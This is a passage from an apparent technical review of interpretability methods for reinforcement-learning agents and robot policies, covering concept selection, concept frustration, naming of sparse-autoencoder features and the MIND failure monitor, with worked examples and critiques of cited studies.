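Prototypes let people learn from a concept before anyone has a word for it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that using familiar words encourages researchers to assume a machine's concept matches their own, and they propose inventing new words. They cite the grandmaster study, which Kim also worked on, as showing that AlphaZero's concepts were alien but learnable, though 11 extra puzzles are too little evidence for that claim.

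Learning by example is also of limited use for inspecting an agent, because a player can learn to make AlphaZero's moves without being able to tell when the concept applies. The grandmasters' scores measured agreement with AlphaZero's moves, so they don't show whether the grandmasters had this ability. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test, in which a person has to predict the value of a "superhuman chess concept" for a new position.

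Agreement with AlphaZero is also a poor standard for finding its mistakes. The method treats the line the search chooses as the better one, so a mistake the search also makes becomes a positive example. Even very strong agents make such mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack that defeats the Go program KataGo even when its search makes up to ten million visits per move, and a human expert learned to carry it out without a computer. If a concept search found a consistent mistake of this kind, the teachability filter might let it through, because the student gets credit for copying the teacher even when the teacher is wrong.

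Other flaws would probably never reach the filter. Schut and colleagues kept only positions where two late versions of an agent disagreed, and two late versions of the CoinRun agent would probably agree on moving right. An error confined to a few unusual positions would supply too few prototypes to teach. The novelty filter could also remove shortcuts, since they often rely on familiar things, such as the enemy's paddle in Pong.

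Lin and colleagues studied a checkmate that Leela Chess Zero undervalued. When they switched off a single feature on the square g2, the probability of the mating move rose from 28.8% to 90.6%. The feature detects the player's own pawns, one of the most familiar concepts in chess, so a search that kept only concepts absent from human games would probably have discarded it.

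## Concepts proposed by people and language models

Clustering, factorisation and sparse autoencoders find features first and leave people to interpret them. Another approach starts with a concept proposed by a person or a language model. A program tests the concept against data or an agent's behaviour, and a person accepts, rejects or revises it before the next round. Every concept therefore has a name from the start, but the risk of circularity is greater because the concepts again come from someone's existing vocabulary. The process avoids circularity only if the test can show the proposer that something is missing.

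### What the person sees and decides

Two early systems gave the person quite different roles. Neither deals with agents, but both show what a person can contribute.

*Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) uses tables of counts, such as hospital records that list each patient's diagnoses and drugs as codes. The user names a few concepts, such as anxiety, and gives one code for each. The program then suggests more codes, one at a time, and the user decides whether each belongs to the concept. A concept is present if a record contains at least one of its codes, and a simple model makes predictions from the concepts alone.

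The program estimates how much each unused code would improve the predictions and keeps the top 5%. From these, it suggests the code that occurs most often in the same records as the codes the user has already accepted. Without this second step, it would suggest insomnia codes for an anxiety concept if the two conditions had similar effects on the outcome. But relying only on co-occurrence could miss half of a concept like diabetes, whose two types affect different patients.

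After ten suggestions per concept, the learned concepts matched the intended ones with 78% accuracy on the hospital data and 71% on restaurant reviews. The best competing interactive methods reached 65% and 61%. The final predictions were less accurate than those of an unrestricted model, at 61% against 67% for the hospital data and 78% against 94% for the reviews. Lage and Doshi-Velez think that going beyond the concepts the user starts with would narrow this gap the most.

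Lage and Doshi-Velez simulated their user with a program that accepted any code on a hand-written list. They acknowledge that real people may misjudge a suggestion. The program also couldn't come up with new concepts in response to suggestions, so the experiments show that the loop can recover a vocabulary someone already has, but not that it can extend one.

The user's veto could even hide what an investigator of a trained agent most wants to know. Refusing to count insomnia as anxiety is sensible, even if counting it would improve the predictions. But a user would also refuse to include the enemy's paddle in the concept "position of the ball", and the explanation would then omit the Pong agent's shortcut. Rejected suggestions that improve the predictions are good candidates for new concepts, but the method uses them only to make later suggestions more acceptable.

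*Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents ConceptExtract, a system that lets users invent concepts while analysing an image model. It cuts images into patches and arranges them on a t-SNE map of the model's activations, with colours showing where the model made mistakes. A user who notices a pattern marks four or five patches that contain it and the same number that don't. A small network then takes about 50 seconds to learn to recognise the pattern from the activations. The user corrects the network's most confident mistakes and repeats the process until the results look right.

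One of the models had to find lost cargo on roads. A user exploring the map noticed that the model sometimes missed objects under the shadow of a tree, and created the concept "shadow" to see whether this was a coincidence. The model did perform worse on images with shadows. Zhao and colleagues then added artificial shadows to the training images, which raised the overlap between predicted and actual cargo from 50.6% to 53.1%, and from 57.4% to 58.6% in a second model. It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the shadows themselves without a comparison to another alteration of the images.

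The system also showed that a "human face" concept strongly influenced whether a model recognised a tench, a fish that people in the training photographs often hold up for the camera. Earlier researchers had found the same shortcut in a different network, so the photographs are probably the cause.

These are better examples of discovery than the hospital study, because the user did not start with a list of concepts that included "shadow". But the search started from visible mistakes, and the Pong agent made hardly any in ordinary play. The evidence about users is also limited, since Zhao and colleagues showed the system to one industry expert over a video call and say they don't yet know which parts of the interface help.

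### Selecting concepts by their effect on decisions

A program can also decide which proposals to keep. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) starts with a bank of yes-or-no concepts written by people or a language model, and selects a few for a new agent's concept bottleneck. Its method, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), keeps a concept if dropping it would make the agent confuse situations that have different consequences.

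To measure this, they use the action values $Q(s,a)$ of an agent trained without concepts. This is the total future reward that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. The distance between two states is the largest difference in value for any action:

$$D(s,s') = \max_a |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|.$$

If $g(s)$ lists the values of the selected concepts in state $s$, the abstraction error is the largest distance between two states that these concepts cannot tell apart:

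$$\epsilon(g) = \max_{g(s)=g(s')} D(s,s').$$

A result from earlier work on grouping states then limits how much reward the concepts can cost. With $V^*(s)$ for the value of the best policy and $V_g(s)$ for the best policy that sees only the concepts,

$$V^*(s) - V_g(s) \le \frac{2\epsilon(g)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Raman and colleagues illustrate this with four states in a ring. The agent can move left, move right or stay, and it earns 1 point for each step it begins in state 1 or 3. With $\gamma = 0.9$, which fits the rewards they report, the action values are as follows.

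| State | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 |

The concept "even number" groups state 1 with 3 and state 2 with 4. The rows within each group are identical, so $\epsilon = 0$. The agent can stay on odd numbers and move off even ones, which earns 9.5 on average over the four starting states.

The concept "divisible by 3" separates state 3 from states 1, 2 and 4, which look the same to the agent, so it has to take the same action in all three. Staying is worth 10 in state 1 but 8.1 in state 2, so $\epsilon = 1.9$. The agent's best choice is to keep moving in one direction until it reaches state 3, which means leaving state 1 when it should stay. Its average falls to about 9.1.

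The bound is exact for the first concept, since an error of zero guarantees no loss. For the second, it allows a loss of $2 \times 1.9 / 0.01 = 380$ points, although no policy can earn more than 10 and the actual loss is at most 0.9. Raman and colleagues note that the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is standard and hard to improve. The abstraction error is therefore more useful for comparing sets of concepts than for predicting the loss from using a set.

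### The optimisation and its results

DRS selects at most $k$ of the $K$ concepts in the bank by solving

$$\min_{x,Y} \sum_{s,s'} D(s,s')\,(1-Y_{s,s'}) \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_j x_j \le k, \quad Y_{s,s'} \le \sum_j x_j\,\mathbf{1}[c_j(s)\ne c_j(s')].$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if the program selects concept $c_j$, and $Y_{s,s'}$ can be 1 only if some selected concept differs between the two states. The objective thus penalizes each unseparated pair in proportion to the distance between its states. Another constraint makes the program separate at least a given share, normally 75%, of the pairs in which the trained agent acts differently. A last constraint makes it separate the most distant pairs first.

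With this last constraint, and without the one about differing actions, Raman and colleagues prove that DRS finds the smallest abstraction error possible with $k$ concepts. The proof doesn't cover the method as they ran it, because in the experiments they dropped the ordering constraint, which was too strict and gave worse results in CartPole. The program then minimises the sum of the distances, which can lead to a different choice. Suppose one concept separates a single pair at distance 5, another separates three pairs at distance 2, and there is room for only one. Minimising the sum selects the second concept, since it leaves a total of 5 instead of 6, but the largest remaining distance is then 5 instead of 2.

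They compared DRS with random selection and two simpler rules on five tasks, selecting a quarter of the bank each time. When the agent received the true concept values, it earned 159% more reward with DRS than with the best alternative in CartPole, 44% more in a blood glucose simulator, 28% more in a grid world with a key and a door, and 5% more in Boxing. DRS did poorly in Pong. In the grid world, it kept three of the four concepts for the direction the agent faces, which the two simpler rules left out.

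In practice, a network detects the concepts and sometimes makes mistakes. If a detector is right with probability $\delta$, two states that differ on its concept still get different values with probability $\delta^2 + (1-\delta)^2$, which is 0.905 for a 95% accurate detector and 0.745 for an 85% accurate one. A variant called DRS-log accounts for these errors. With imperfect detectors, DRS and DRS-log were the best or close to the best in all four tasks tested, including Pong.

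Raman and colleagues also report that DRS selects the same 112 of 312 concepts that people had kept for a set of bird photographs. But ranking the concepts by how much they vary gave the same 112, so this is weak evidence for DRS, the more elaborate method.

DRS also has no criterion for choosing an intended cue over a shortcut. Its bank of 228 concepts for Pong included the positions of the ball and the enemy's paddle. Since the ball and that paddle are nearly always at the same height, concepts about either one separate almost the same pairs of states.

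### Finding gaps in the bank

DRS can't select a concept that nobody put in the bank, but its error measure could help reveal that one is missing. If the abstraction error is still large when the whole bank is selected, there are two states that every concept describes identically, although the trained agent expects quite different rewards in them. If the bank for the ring contained only "divisible by 3", the worst pairs would be states 1 and 2 and states 1 and 4. A person could compare these states, propose "even number", add it to the bank and compute the error again.

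This would turn selection into a loop that can add new concepts. Raman and colleagues don't propose it, and their program as run would hide the signal because it first merges states on which all the concepts agree. One would have to compare the states before merging them.

A large error can also have other causes. The program estimates the action values, and if each can be off by $\delta$, a distance can be off by $2\delta$. The worst pair among millions may simply have the worst estimates. The bank may also contain the right concept but with too coarse a threshold. Finally, two states can have very different values but need the same action, for example when one is nearly won and the other nearly lost.

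A small error is even less conclusive. If the Pong bank left out the ball but kept the enemy's paddle, the error would stay small in ordinary play, because the paddle's height could be used in place of the ball's. The method can detect a missing concept only if the bank has no good substitute for it, and a shortcut works because it is a good substitute during training.

### Language models as labellers and proposers

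A language model can save people work in this loop by labelling examples of concepts they have chosen, or by choosing the concepts itself, which, unlike labelling, could also widen the vocabulary of concepts.

Labels are expensive because an agent may pass through millions of states in training. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, reduce the number by asking only about informative states. They let the current agent play, keep a random sample of states so that near-identical frames don't fill the set, and train several concept predictors. They then request labels where the predictors disagree most:

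$$\alpha(s) = 1 - (\text{share of predictors that give the most common answer}).$$

If three of five predictors output "door open" and two output "door closed", the score is 0.4. After training on the new labels, they freeze the part of the network that detects concepts and train the part that chooses actions. They then repeat the process, because a better agent reaches situations that an early agent never reaches.

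Ye and colleagues needed at most 500 labels in three simple environments and 5,000 in Boxing and Pong, with no loss of reward. Their "human" labels came from the game's internal state, so they contained few of the errors people make. Labels from GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, worked well in some environments and less well in others. Newer models would probably label more accurately, but that wouldn't add concepts to the list. Disagreement between predictors shows where a listed concept is hard to recognise, but it doesn't show where the agent needs a concept that isn't listed.

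In *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a language model chooses the concepts. For the task "Open the microwave door", GPT-4 listed only "microwave door handle". A vision model then outlines the handle in the robot's camera images. The outlines are often wrong, so the robot's policy learns to reproduce them from its own activations instead of receiving them as input. The policy earns extra reward for reaching views where it still reproduces the outlines badly, which encourages it to explore around the handle. With these outlines, the method did better than every alternative on four of five simulated tasks, and it succeeded 80% of the time on a real robot arm.

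The handle is a sensible choice, but GPT-4 chose it from the instruction, without any information about the robot's behaviour. A list made this way describes what an agent should attend to, which may differ from what it does attend to. For example, a language model given the instruction "collect the coin" would surely propose the coin, but the CoinRun agent would still run past it.

*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) uses training to adjust concepts that a language model has defined. Its agents follow logical rules such as "go right if left of a ladder". The meaning of "left of" depends on the game. In Kangaroo the player also has to be on the ladder's platform, while in Seaquest height doesn't matter. For each relation, a language model writes a short program that takes the relative position of two objects and returns a truth value between 0 and 1. A small network starts out imitating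 this program, and training then adjusts the network so that the agent earns more reward. A penalty for departing from the program can fade as training goes on.

The table gives average scores in simplified versions of two games, without enemies.

| How the agent got its relations | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 1,112 | 783 |
| Written by Claude 4 Sonnet | 910 | 559 |
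| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| Written by GPT-4o, then adjusted | 3,540 | 874 |
| Written by Claude 4 Sonnet, then adjusted | 3,625 | 981 |

In Kangaroo, neither the language model nor the reward was enough alone, but together they nearly matched the experts. Scores rose during training as the relations moved away from the language model's versions, which were a useful starting point but inaccurate as definitions. In Seaquest, reward alone did almost as well as the best combination.

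The adjustment can also change a relation so much that its name misleads people reading the rules. In some runs, "left of ladder" responded to a ladder on a different platform, and "on ladder" favoured the top platform, probably because reaching it earns a large reward.

Training on reward changed the definitions of the relations in Shindo and colleagues' agents, but not the list of relations. Language models also wrote the agents' rules, which mention ladders, monkeys, thrown coconuts, divers and low oxygen. A person would list much the same things after playing for a few minutes. Discovery methods have found stranger concepts in Atari agents, such as an emulator bug that lets a ball through a wall and the loss of the last life.

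None of these studies compares a language model's proposals with features found inside the same agent, which would directly test whether the proposals widen the vocabulary. The limited evidence suggests that the proposals make the vocabulary longer but not much less conventional. A language model can easily produce hundreds of candidates that one researcher would not have bothered to write down, and a method like DRS can sort them. But the candidates come from descriptions of the game or task. To propose "the wall at the end of the level", a language model would probably need to see how the agent plays, preferably in situations where it fails.

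### Unlabelled slots and leakage

Another compromise is to keep the human concepts and add unlabeled slots, which training can fill with whatever else the agent needs. The residual layer of Zabounidis and colleagues is an example.

The main risk is leakage, in which information reaches the decision without appearing in the concepts that people read. For example, a Pong agent might have one listed concept, "ball above paddle", and one free slot. The free slot could come to encode the height of the enemy's paddle, and the agent could choose its moves from that alone. The listed concept would still be accurate, because training rewards accuracy, but it would have no influence on the agent's moves. Measuring how well an agent predicts its concepts therefore can't rule out leakage. Testing for it requires blanking out the free slots, or changing the listed concepts, and observing how the agent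 plays.

Even without a free slot, extra information can leak through a supposedly yes-or-no concept if the agent receives a graded score. A score of 4 for "ball above paddle" might mean that the ball is far above the paddle, and a score of 0.5 that it is only just above. Raman and colleagues pass on such scores from their imperfect detectors without rounding them, to preserve information. Their agents may therefore distinguish states that the theory treats as identical, which would improve performance but make the list of concepts a less complete account of the agents' decisions.

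*Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) goes further and leaves every slot unlabelled. Its agents fight as a team in the strategy game StarCraft, and each sees only part of the battlefield. Each agent compresses its history into 8, 16 or 24 concept slots and estimates the value of its actions from them. Training also requires that each agent's slots contain enough information to rebuild its observation, and that the whole team's slots together contain enough to rebuild the full state of the game. The method won more battles than the alternatives, especially on the hardest maps, though eight slots were too few for some of these.

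Sun and colleagues name the slots afterwards. They measure how strongly each slot affects the reconstruction of each part of the observation, such as the state of a particular enemy, and then match each part to a different slot. In one battle, the slot matched to an enemy unit became much more active just as the team began a coordinated counter-attack, which looks like a shared decision about whom to target.

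That reading is plausible, but the matching always produces an assignment, even if a slot responds to several things or to none in particular. The only available names are the fields that the game's designers put into the observation, so no slot could be named after a concept such as "ambush". Each slot also holds a whole vector, which can contain a lot of information that its name doesn't cover. The main experiments don't test for this or check whether editing a slot changes the team's tactics.

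### Concept frustration

In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) try to detect when a list of human concepts is incomplete, rather than giving a model free slots. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But on a round Earth, going deeper underground shortens both. The missing concept, depth, contradicts the expected relation between the two distances. Parisini and colleagues call this concept frustration.

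To measure it, they train a concept bottleneck and a sparse autoencoder on the same activations. The bottleneck gives a direction $q$ for each human concept, and the autoencoder gives a direction $d$ for each unlabelled feature. If $S(u,v)$ is the similarity of two directions, between −1 and 1, then concepts 1 and 2 are frustrated by a feature when

$$\mathrm{sign}\,S(q_1,q_2) \ne \mathrm{sign}\,\big[S(q_1,d)\,S(q_2,d)\big].$$

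Suppose the two polar distances have a similarity of −0.6, and a depth feature has similarities of −0.7 and −0.5 with them. The product of the depth feature's two similarities is 0.35, which is positive, while the similarity between the polar distances is negative, so the signs disagree. The strength of this frustration is 0.35, and the score for a pair of concepts is the highest strength over all features.

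Ordinary similarity between directions didn't work well here, because many features have nothing to do with the task. Parisini and colleagues therefore weight directions by their effect on the answer of a separate network trained on the task:

$$S(u,v) = \frac{u^\top F v}{\sqrt{u^\top F u}\,\sqrt{v^\top F v}}, \qquad F = \text{average of } p(1-p)\,g g^\top.$$

The network gives one of two answers with probability $p$, and $g$ is the gradient of its score with respect to the activations. The average covers inputs for which neither answer is clearly more likely. In 50 simulations of each kind of Earth, the weighted measure was higher for the round Earth (p-value 0.005), while the unweighted measure did not clearly differ between the two (p-value 0.12).

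They also tested two real tasks, each with one concept left out. The first was recognising sarcastic headlines from positive and negative sentiment, without the intensity of the sentiment. The second was telling gulls from terns by their white upper parts and gull-like shape, without the wing pattern. In both, adding the missing concept lowered the frustration between the other two concepts. Each result had a p-value of 0.049 over ten overlapping splits of the data, only just below the usual threshold. The researchers also knew the missing concept beforehand and had picked it because leaving it out would cause frustration. Nobody has yet used the measure to find an unknown concept, or applied it to an agent.

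The measure can't detect anything if $g$ is the same for every input, because every similarity is then exactly 1 or −1 and the signs always agree. This happens when an agent chooses between two actions whose scores are linear functions of the layer's activations, as they are for the last hidden layer of a deep Q-network. Using the measure would then require an earlier layer or a task with more actions.

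Frustration would probably also miss the Pong shortcut. The heights of the ball, the agent's paddle and the enemy's paddle all rise together, so all three relations between them are positive and there is no contradiction. Frustration detects missing concepts that upset what people expect, and a shortcut often fits those expectations.

### Where the proposer's choices remain

The effect of the data depends on who searches it and how. ConceptExtract directs people towards errors, and DRS uses states that one trained agent visits. Shindo and colleagues removed all enemies from the games while learning their relations, then froze the relations before the agents had to play with enemies.

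These methods often restrict the form of a concept more than a sparse autoencoder does. DRS accepts only yes-or-no tests from the bank. The relations in GRAIL depend only on the relative positions of two objects, so they can't express that an enemy is approaching quickly. ConceptExtract is more flexible, but a concept must still be visible in an image patch and recognisable from the chosen layer. Its "dogs" concept was far less accurate with activations from the cargo model than with those from a general image classifier, presumably because the cargo task didn't require telling dogs from other obstacles.

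The main advantage of starting with proposed concepts is that they come with names, but a name is reliable only while the concept's definition stays fixed. A hospital concept remains readable because a person can inspect its list of codes. When training can change the definition, as in GRAIL, the familiar name may make people less likely to check the definition.

Reward is a poor test of whether a concept has its intended meaning. In the full version of Seaquest, the agent with expert-written relations earned the highest score but never completed the goal of rescuing all six divers. An agent with adjusted relations scored lower but completed the goal about once per game. When the concepts are put into a new agent, as in DRS, that agent's reward also gives no information about the original agent.

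## Naming discovered features

Clustering, factorisation and sparse autoencoders produce features without names, so someone has to name them. A name is a claim about when the feature is active. This claim can be wrong even if the feature is real, and most readers of an explanation see only the name.

### Reading the strongest examples

The simplest way to name a feature is to describe what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common, as Hilton and colleagues did for the CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). Four of their 16 labels contain the word "or", for example "agent or enemy moving right", and two labels appear twice. Hilton and colleagues warn that the image patches may give an incomplete picture, because a viewer sees only a few of them and little of their surroundings.

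The patches that most strongly activate the feature named "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" all contain a buzzsaw, but Hilton later pointed out that the feature is often active on platforms with no buzzsaw.

This can happen whenever a feature responds to two things at once. Suppose a feature has a strength of 2 on any platform and gains another 1 if there is also a buzzsaw. Of 1,000 patches with a platform, 50 also have a buzzsaw. The 50 strongest patches then all show a buzzsaw, and anyone looking at them would name the feature "buzzsaw". Yet 95% of the patches where the feature is active have no buzzsaw.

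Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, describe a feature in a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The feature was strongest when the robot grasped chess pieces in one particular office, but it was also active, more weakly, on chess boards in other places. Someone who saw only the strongest examples could easily mistake it for a feature of that office.

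A partial remedy is to look at random examples from the whole range of activation strengths, along with some where the feature is inactive. This takes longer and still depends on what the viewer notices.

### Precision and recall

If the recordings have labels, a program can compare each feature with each labelled concept. Let $F$ be the set of inputs on which the feature is active and $C$ the set on which the concept applies. Then

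$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|C|}.$$

Swann and colleagues also found a feature that was active when the robot grasped a lid, whether metal, glass, paper or plastic. Of their 2,000 recorded episodes, 135 had an instruction containing the word "lid". The feature was active in 116 of these and in 336 other episodes. If the feature is named "the instruction mentions a lid", its recall is 116/135, or 86%, and its precision is 116/452, or 26%.

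A precision of 26% would normally rule a name out. But the other 336 episodes had instructions such as moving a pot and opening it, which the robot carries out by grasping the lid. If it does so in all 336, the name "the robot grasps a lid" has a precision of 100%. Its recall is unknown, because nobody has labelled every episode in which the robot grasps a lid. A good feature can therefore fail the test because the right label is missing.

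A feature can also have high precision for a label just because the label is usually true. If the arm is moving in 92% of frames, a feature that is active at random will have a precision of about 92% for "arm moving". Precision is therefore informative only when compared with a baseline, such as the precision of a random direction.

Precision and recall also depend on how strong a feature has to be to count as active. In the platform example, "buzzsaw" has a precision of 5% if any activity counts, and 100% with a cut-off of 2.5. The AUROC needs no cut-off. It is the probability that the feature is stronger on a random input with the concept than on a random input without it, so it is 0.5 for a useless feature and 1 for a perfect one.

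Jiao and colleagues used this measure to choose between sparse autoencoders for the chess model Maia-2. They had labels for 93 chess concepts, found the feature that best matched each one, and judged each autoencoder by those matches. As with Karvonen and colleagues' coverage measures, features for concepts outside the list earn no credit, so an autoencoder that finds new concepts could lose to one that matches the 93 better. The designer's list therefore influenced which autoencoder the researchers examined, even though training used no labels.

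A coarse label such as "basket" can also hide a feature's dependence on where the object usually stands. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) rank features by how much their strength differs between tasks that involve a concept and tasks that don't, multiplied by how often the feature is among the most active. Under this measure, a feature for the bowl's usual location could score as well as a feature for the bowl. Grant and colleagues warn that an object and its location in training vary together in every learned feature. They describe a policy that puts a can of soup into a basket but drops it on the floor if someone moves the basket five centimetres.

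### Logical combinations and language models

Sometimes no single concept on a list fits a feature, but a combination does. For the chess feature that detects a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3, the name "pawn on e4 and knight on f3" would have much better recall than "pawn on e4" alone.

A program can search for such names by starting with the best single concepts, extending each with "and", "or" or "but not" and another concept, and keeping the best results for the next round. With 93 concepts, combinations of two already number 17,112, so some will fit a limited set of recordings by luck. The search therefore needs a follow-up test on new recordings.

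An "or" is especially easy to abuse because adding one can never lower precision. It only adds cases in which the name counts as correct. If the search rewards precision and gives recall little weight, it can keep adding alternatives until the name covers nearly everything the feature responds to. The name is then accurate but no longer describes a concept anyone would recognise. The formula can also contain only concepts from the list, however long it gets, so if "platform" is missing, no combination of "buzzsaw" and "coin" will describe the platform feature properly.

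A language model can name a feature without choosing from a list. It can look at frames where the feature is active and frames where it is inactive, and suggest a short description. To check the description, a second model uses it to predict how strong the feature will be on new frames, and a program compares the predictions with the real values. This method allows a much larger vocabulary than a list does, and it is practical to use on thousands of features.

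A language model shown only the image patches that activate a feature most strongly will write "buzzsaw" just as a person would, and it will usually offer a plausible phrase even if the feature has no clear meaning. Checking the label is therefore more important than suggesting it, and the check has to include weak and inactive examples. Even then, a good prediction score can't show which cue the feature responds to when the cues always occur together, as CoinRun's coin and end wall do.

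### MIND's fixed list of names

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* describes MIND, a VLA policy failure monitor that Ahmed, Nag and colleagues built around precision and recall in November 2026. MIND tracks a policy's features during a task, raises an alarm when they depart from the usual pattern, and uses the features' names to explain the alarm.

MIND trains its sparse autoencoder without labels, on each token's activations separately. A token is one patch of a camera image, one word of the instruction or one part of the coming action. But Ahmed and colleagues fix the set of possible feature names before looking at the activations. State concepts describe the present situation, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts describe the next action, such as "gripper closing next". In simulation, the simulator supplies the concept labels.

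A program tries four cut-offs for each feature, from zero to 30% of its maximum strength. A concept qualifies as a name if its precision is at least 90%, its recall is at least 5%, and the feature has been active at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the one with the highest recall becomes the name.

The low cut-offs guard against the buzzsaw mistake. In the example above, the feature's maximum strength is 3, so the highest cut-off is only 0.9. The feature would count as active on bare platforms, and "buzzsaw" would fail with a precision of 5%. The recall requirement is much looser. A feature that is active in only one of every 20 moments before the gripper closes can still get the name "gripper closing next", although it may represent something narrower, such as closing on a particular bowl.

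The names must then pass again on recordings that were not used to choose them. Each feature must be active in at least five episodes, with no more than half of its activity coming from any one episode. For OpenVLA, a VLA policy, Ahmed and colleagues chose names on nine tasks from 12 starting arrangements, then tested the names on eight new arrangements and on a tenth task. On the new arrangements, the names of 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features passed, depending on the set of tasks. Individual neurons, random directions and the features of an untrained copy of OpenVLA produced no valid names.

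Such comparisons are essential because some names are too easy to assign. Ahmed and colleagues tested π0.5, another VLA policy, on a real robot and looked separately at concepts that apply to every action token at once, such as "hand open". In a task with a pot and a stove, 3,231 random directions passed the test for such concepts, compared with 61 autoencoder features. They leave these concepts out of their main count.

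The names also depend partly on chance. Two autoencoders trained on OpenVLA from different random starting points shared 81 to 83% of their named features, but only 73% of the shared features had the same name in both.

### Clamping a named feature

A feature's name may predict when the feature is active but still misdescribe what it does. Ahmed and colleagues therefore clamped features while the policy ran, holding each one fixed at 1.5 times the largest strength it had reached in training. They measured the share of steps on which the robot moved in the named direction. The table shows five of the 14 motion concepts they tested on OpenVLA. Spatial, Object and Goal are sets of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark.

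| Concept | No clamp | Feature clamped | Other features clamped | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move up (Object) | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Turn (Goal) | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Move down (Goal) | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Move down (Spatial) | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Move down (Object) | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

For all but the last two of the 14 concepts in the table, clamping one feature raised the share from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Directions fitted using labels did about as well on those 12 concepts, reaching 0.95 to 1.00, so training without labels made little difference here.

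These results support only the motion names, because clamping did not test state names such as "bowl grasped". If no name for a motion concept had passed the test on new recordings, Ahmed and colleagues clamped the feature that had matched the concept best during naming, as long as its precision was above 50%. A successful clamp is therefore not always evidence for a name that had passed the test.

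On π0.5, clamping had the opposite effect. When Ahmed and colleagues clamped a feature named for movement in one direction, the share of steps in that direction fell from 0.36 to 0.06, compared with 0.48 when they clamped random features. Probes trained on labels also pointed the wrong way, so the researchers attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions. The feature's name correctly predicts the robot's next move, but clamping the feature to steer the arm in the named direction would send it the wrong way.

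### Detecting and explaining failures

MIND's monitor receives only named features. For each one, it records whether the feature is active, how often it has been active over three recent periods, and how often it has switched on or off. A model trained on successful and failed episodes turns these numbers into an alarm score.

On π0.5 in simulation, the named monitor distinguished failed episodes from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a monitor that used all the activations. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so this is a tie. The named monitor caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful episodes, compared with 95% and 6% for the other monitor. There were only 88 successful episodes, so these rates amount to roughly three false alarms against five.

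That is still a good result, because restricting the monitor to named features did not make it worse. On the real robot, neither monitor was reliable. The named monitor scored 0.70 and 0.60 on the two tasks, and the other monitor scored 0.74 and 0.61, with intervals that include chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the short recordings, because the operator ended each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong.

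MIND's explanations are weaker than its alarms. If "gripper closing next" becomes active while "gripper near bowl" stays inactive, MIND reports that the policy decided to close the gripper too early. This treats an inactive feature as a sign that the policy doesn't represent the concept. But a feature's recall can be as low as 5%, so inactivity is poor evidence unless several features for the concept are inactive together. On the real robot, a linear probe could read every listed concept from the activations, including many that had no named feature.

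A language model turns the record of named features into a short note, and its prompt restricts it to the concepts on the list. The notes identified the right kind of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, while a simple rule applied to the same record got 16. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the limit is the set of concepts the record covers. A better language model could not fix this, because it would still have to put any failure outside the list under some other heading.

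### Are most robot features memorised?

MIND is partly a response to Swann and colleagues, who concluded in March 2026 that most features of VLA policies are memorised, meaning that they respond to a particular scene or a few training episodes. Memorised features can still be easy to interpret. Swann and colleagues classed the great majority of features as memorised, but people could interpret 95 of 120 randomly sampled features.

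To sort thousands of features, Swann and colleagues labelled 15 general and 15 memorised ones by hand and trained a classifier on four measurements. For the LIBERO tasks it gives the probability that a feature is general as

$$P = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,r),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Here $o$ is the average number of separate bursts of activity per episode, $c$ is the share of episodes in which the feature is active, $a$ is its average strength, and $r$ is the length of a burst relative to the episode. The table gives the results over all the layers they studied in each language model that reads the images and instruction. DROID is a collection of real robot recordings with far more varied scenes and tasks than LIBERO.

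| Policy and recordings | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

These figures probably overstate memorisation. One feature was active at the start of 73% of LIBERO episodes, whatever the scene or task, apparently because the arm was in its home position. It had one burst per episode, so the formula gives it only a 27% probability of being general. Even a weak feature that was active once in every episode would get no more than about 37%. The classifier in effect requires repeated bursts to call a feature general, although many general events, such as finishing a task, happen once. Swann and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which also affects the lid feature. They also left ambiguous features out of the 30 training examples, so the classifier's near-perfect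 accuracy on those examples is weak evidence that it handles unclear cases well.

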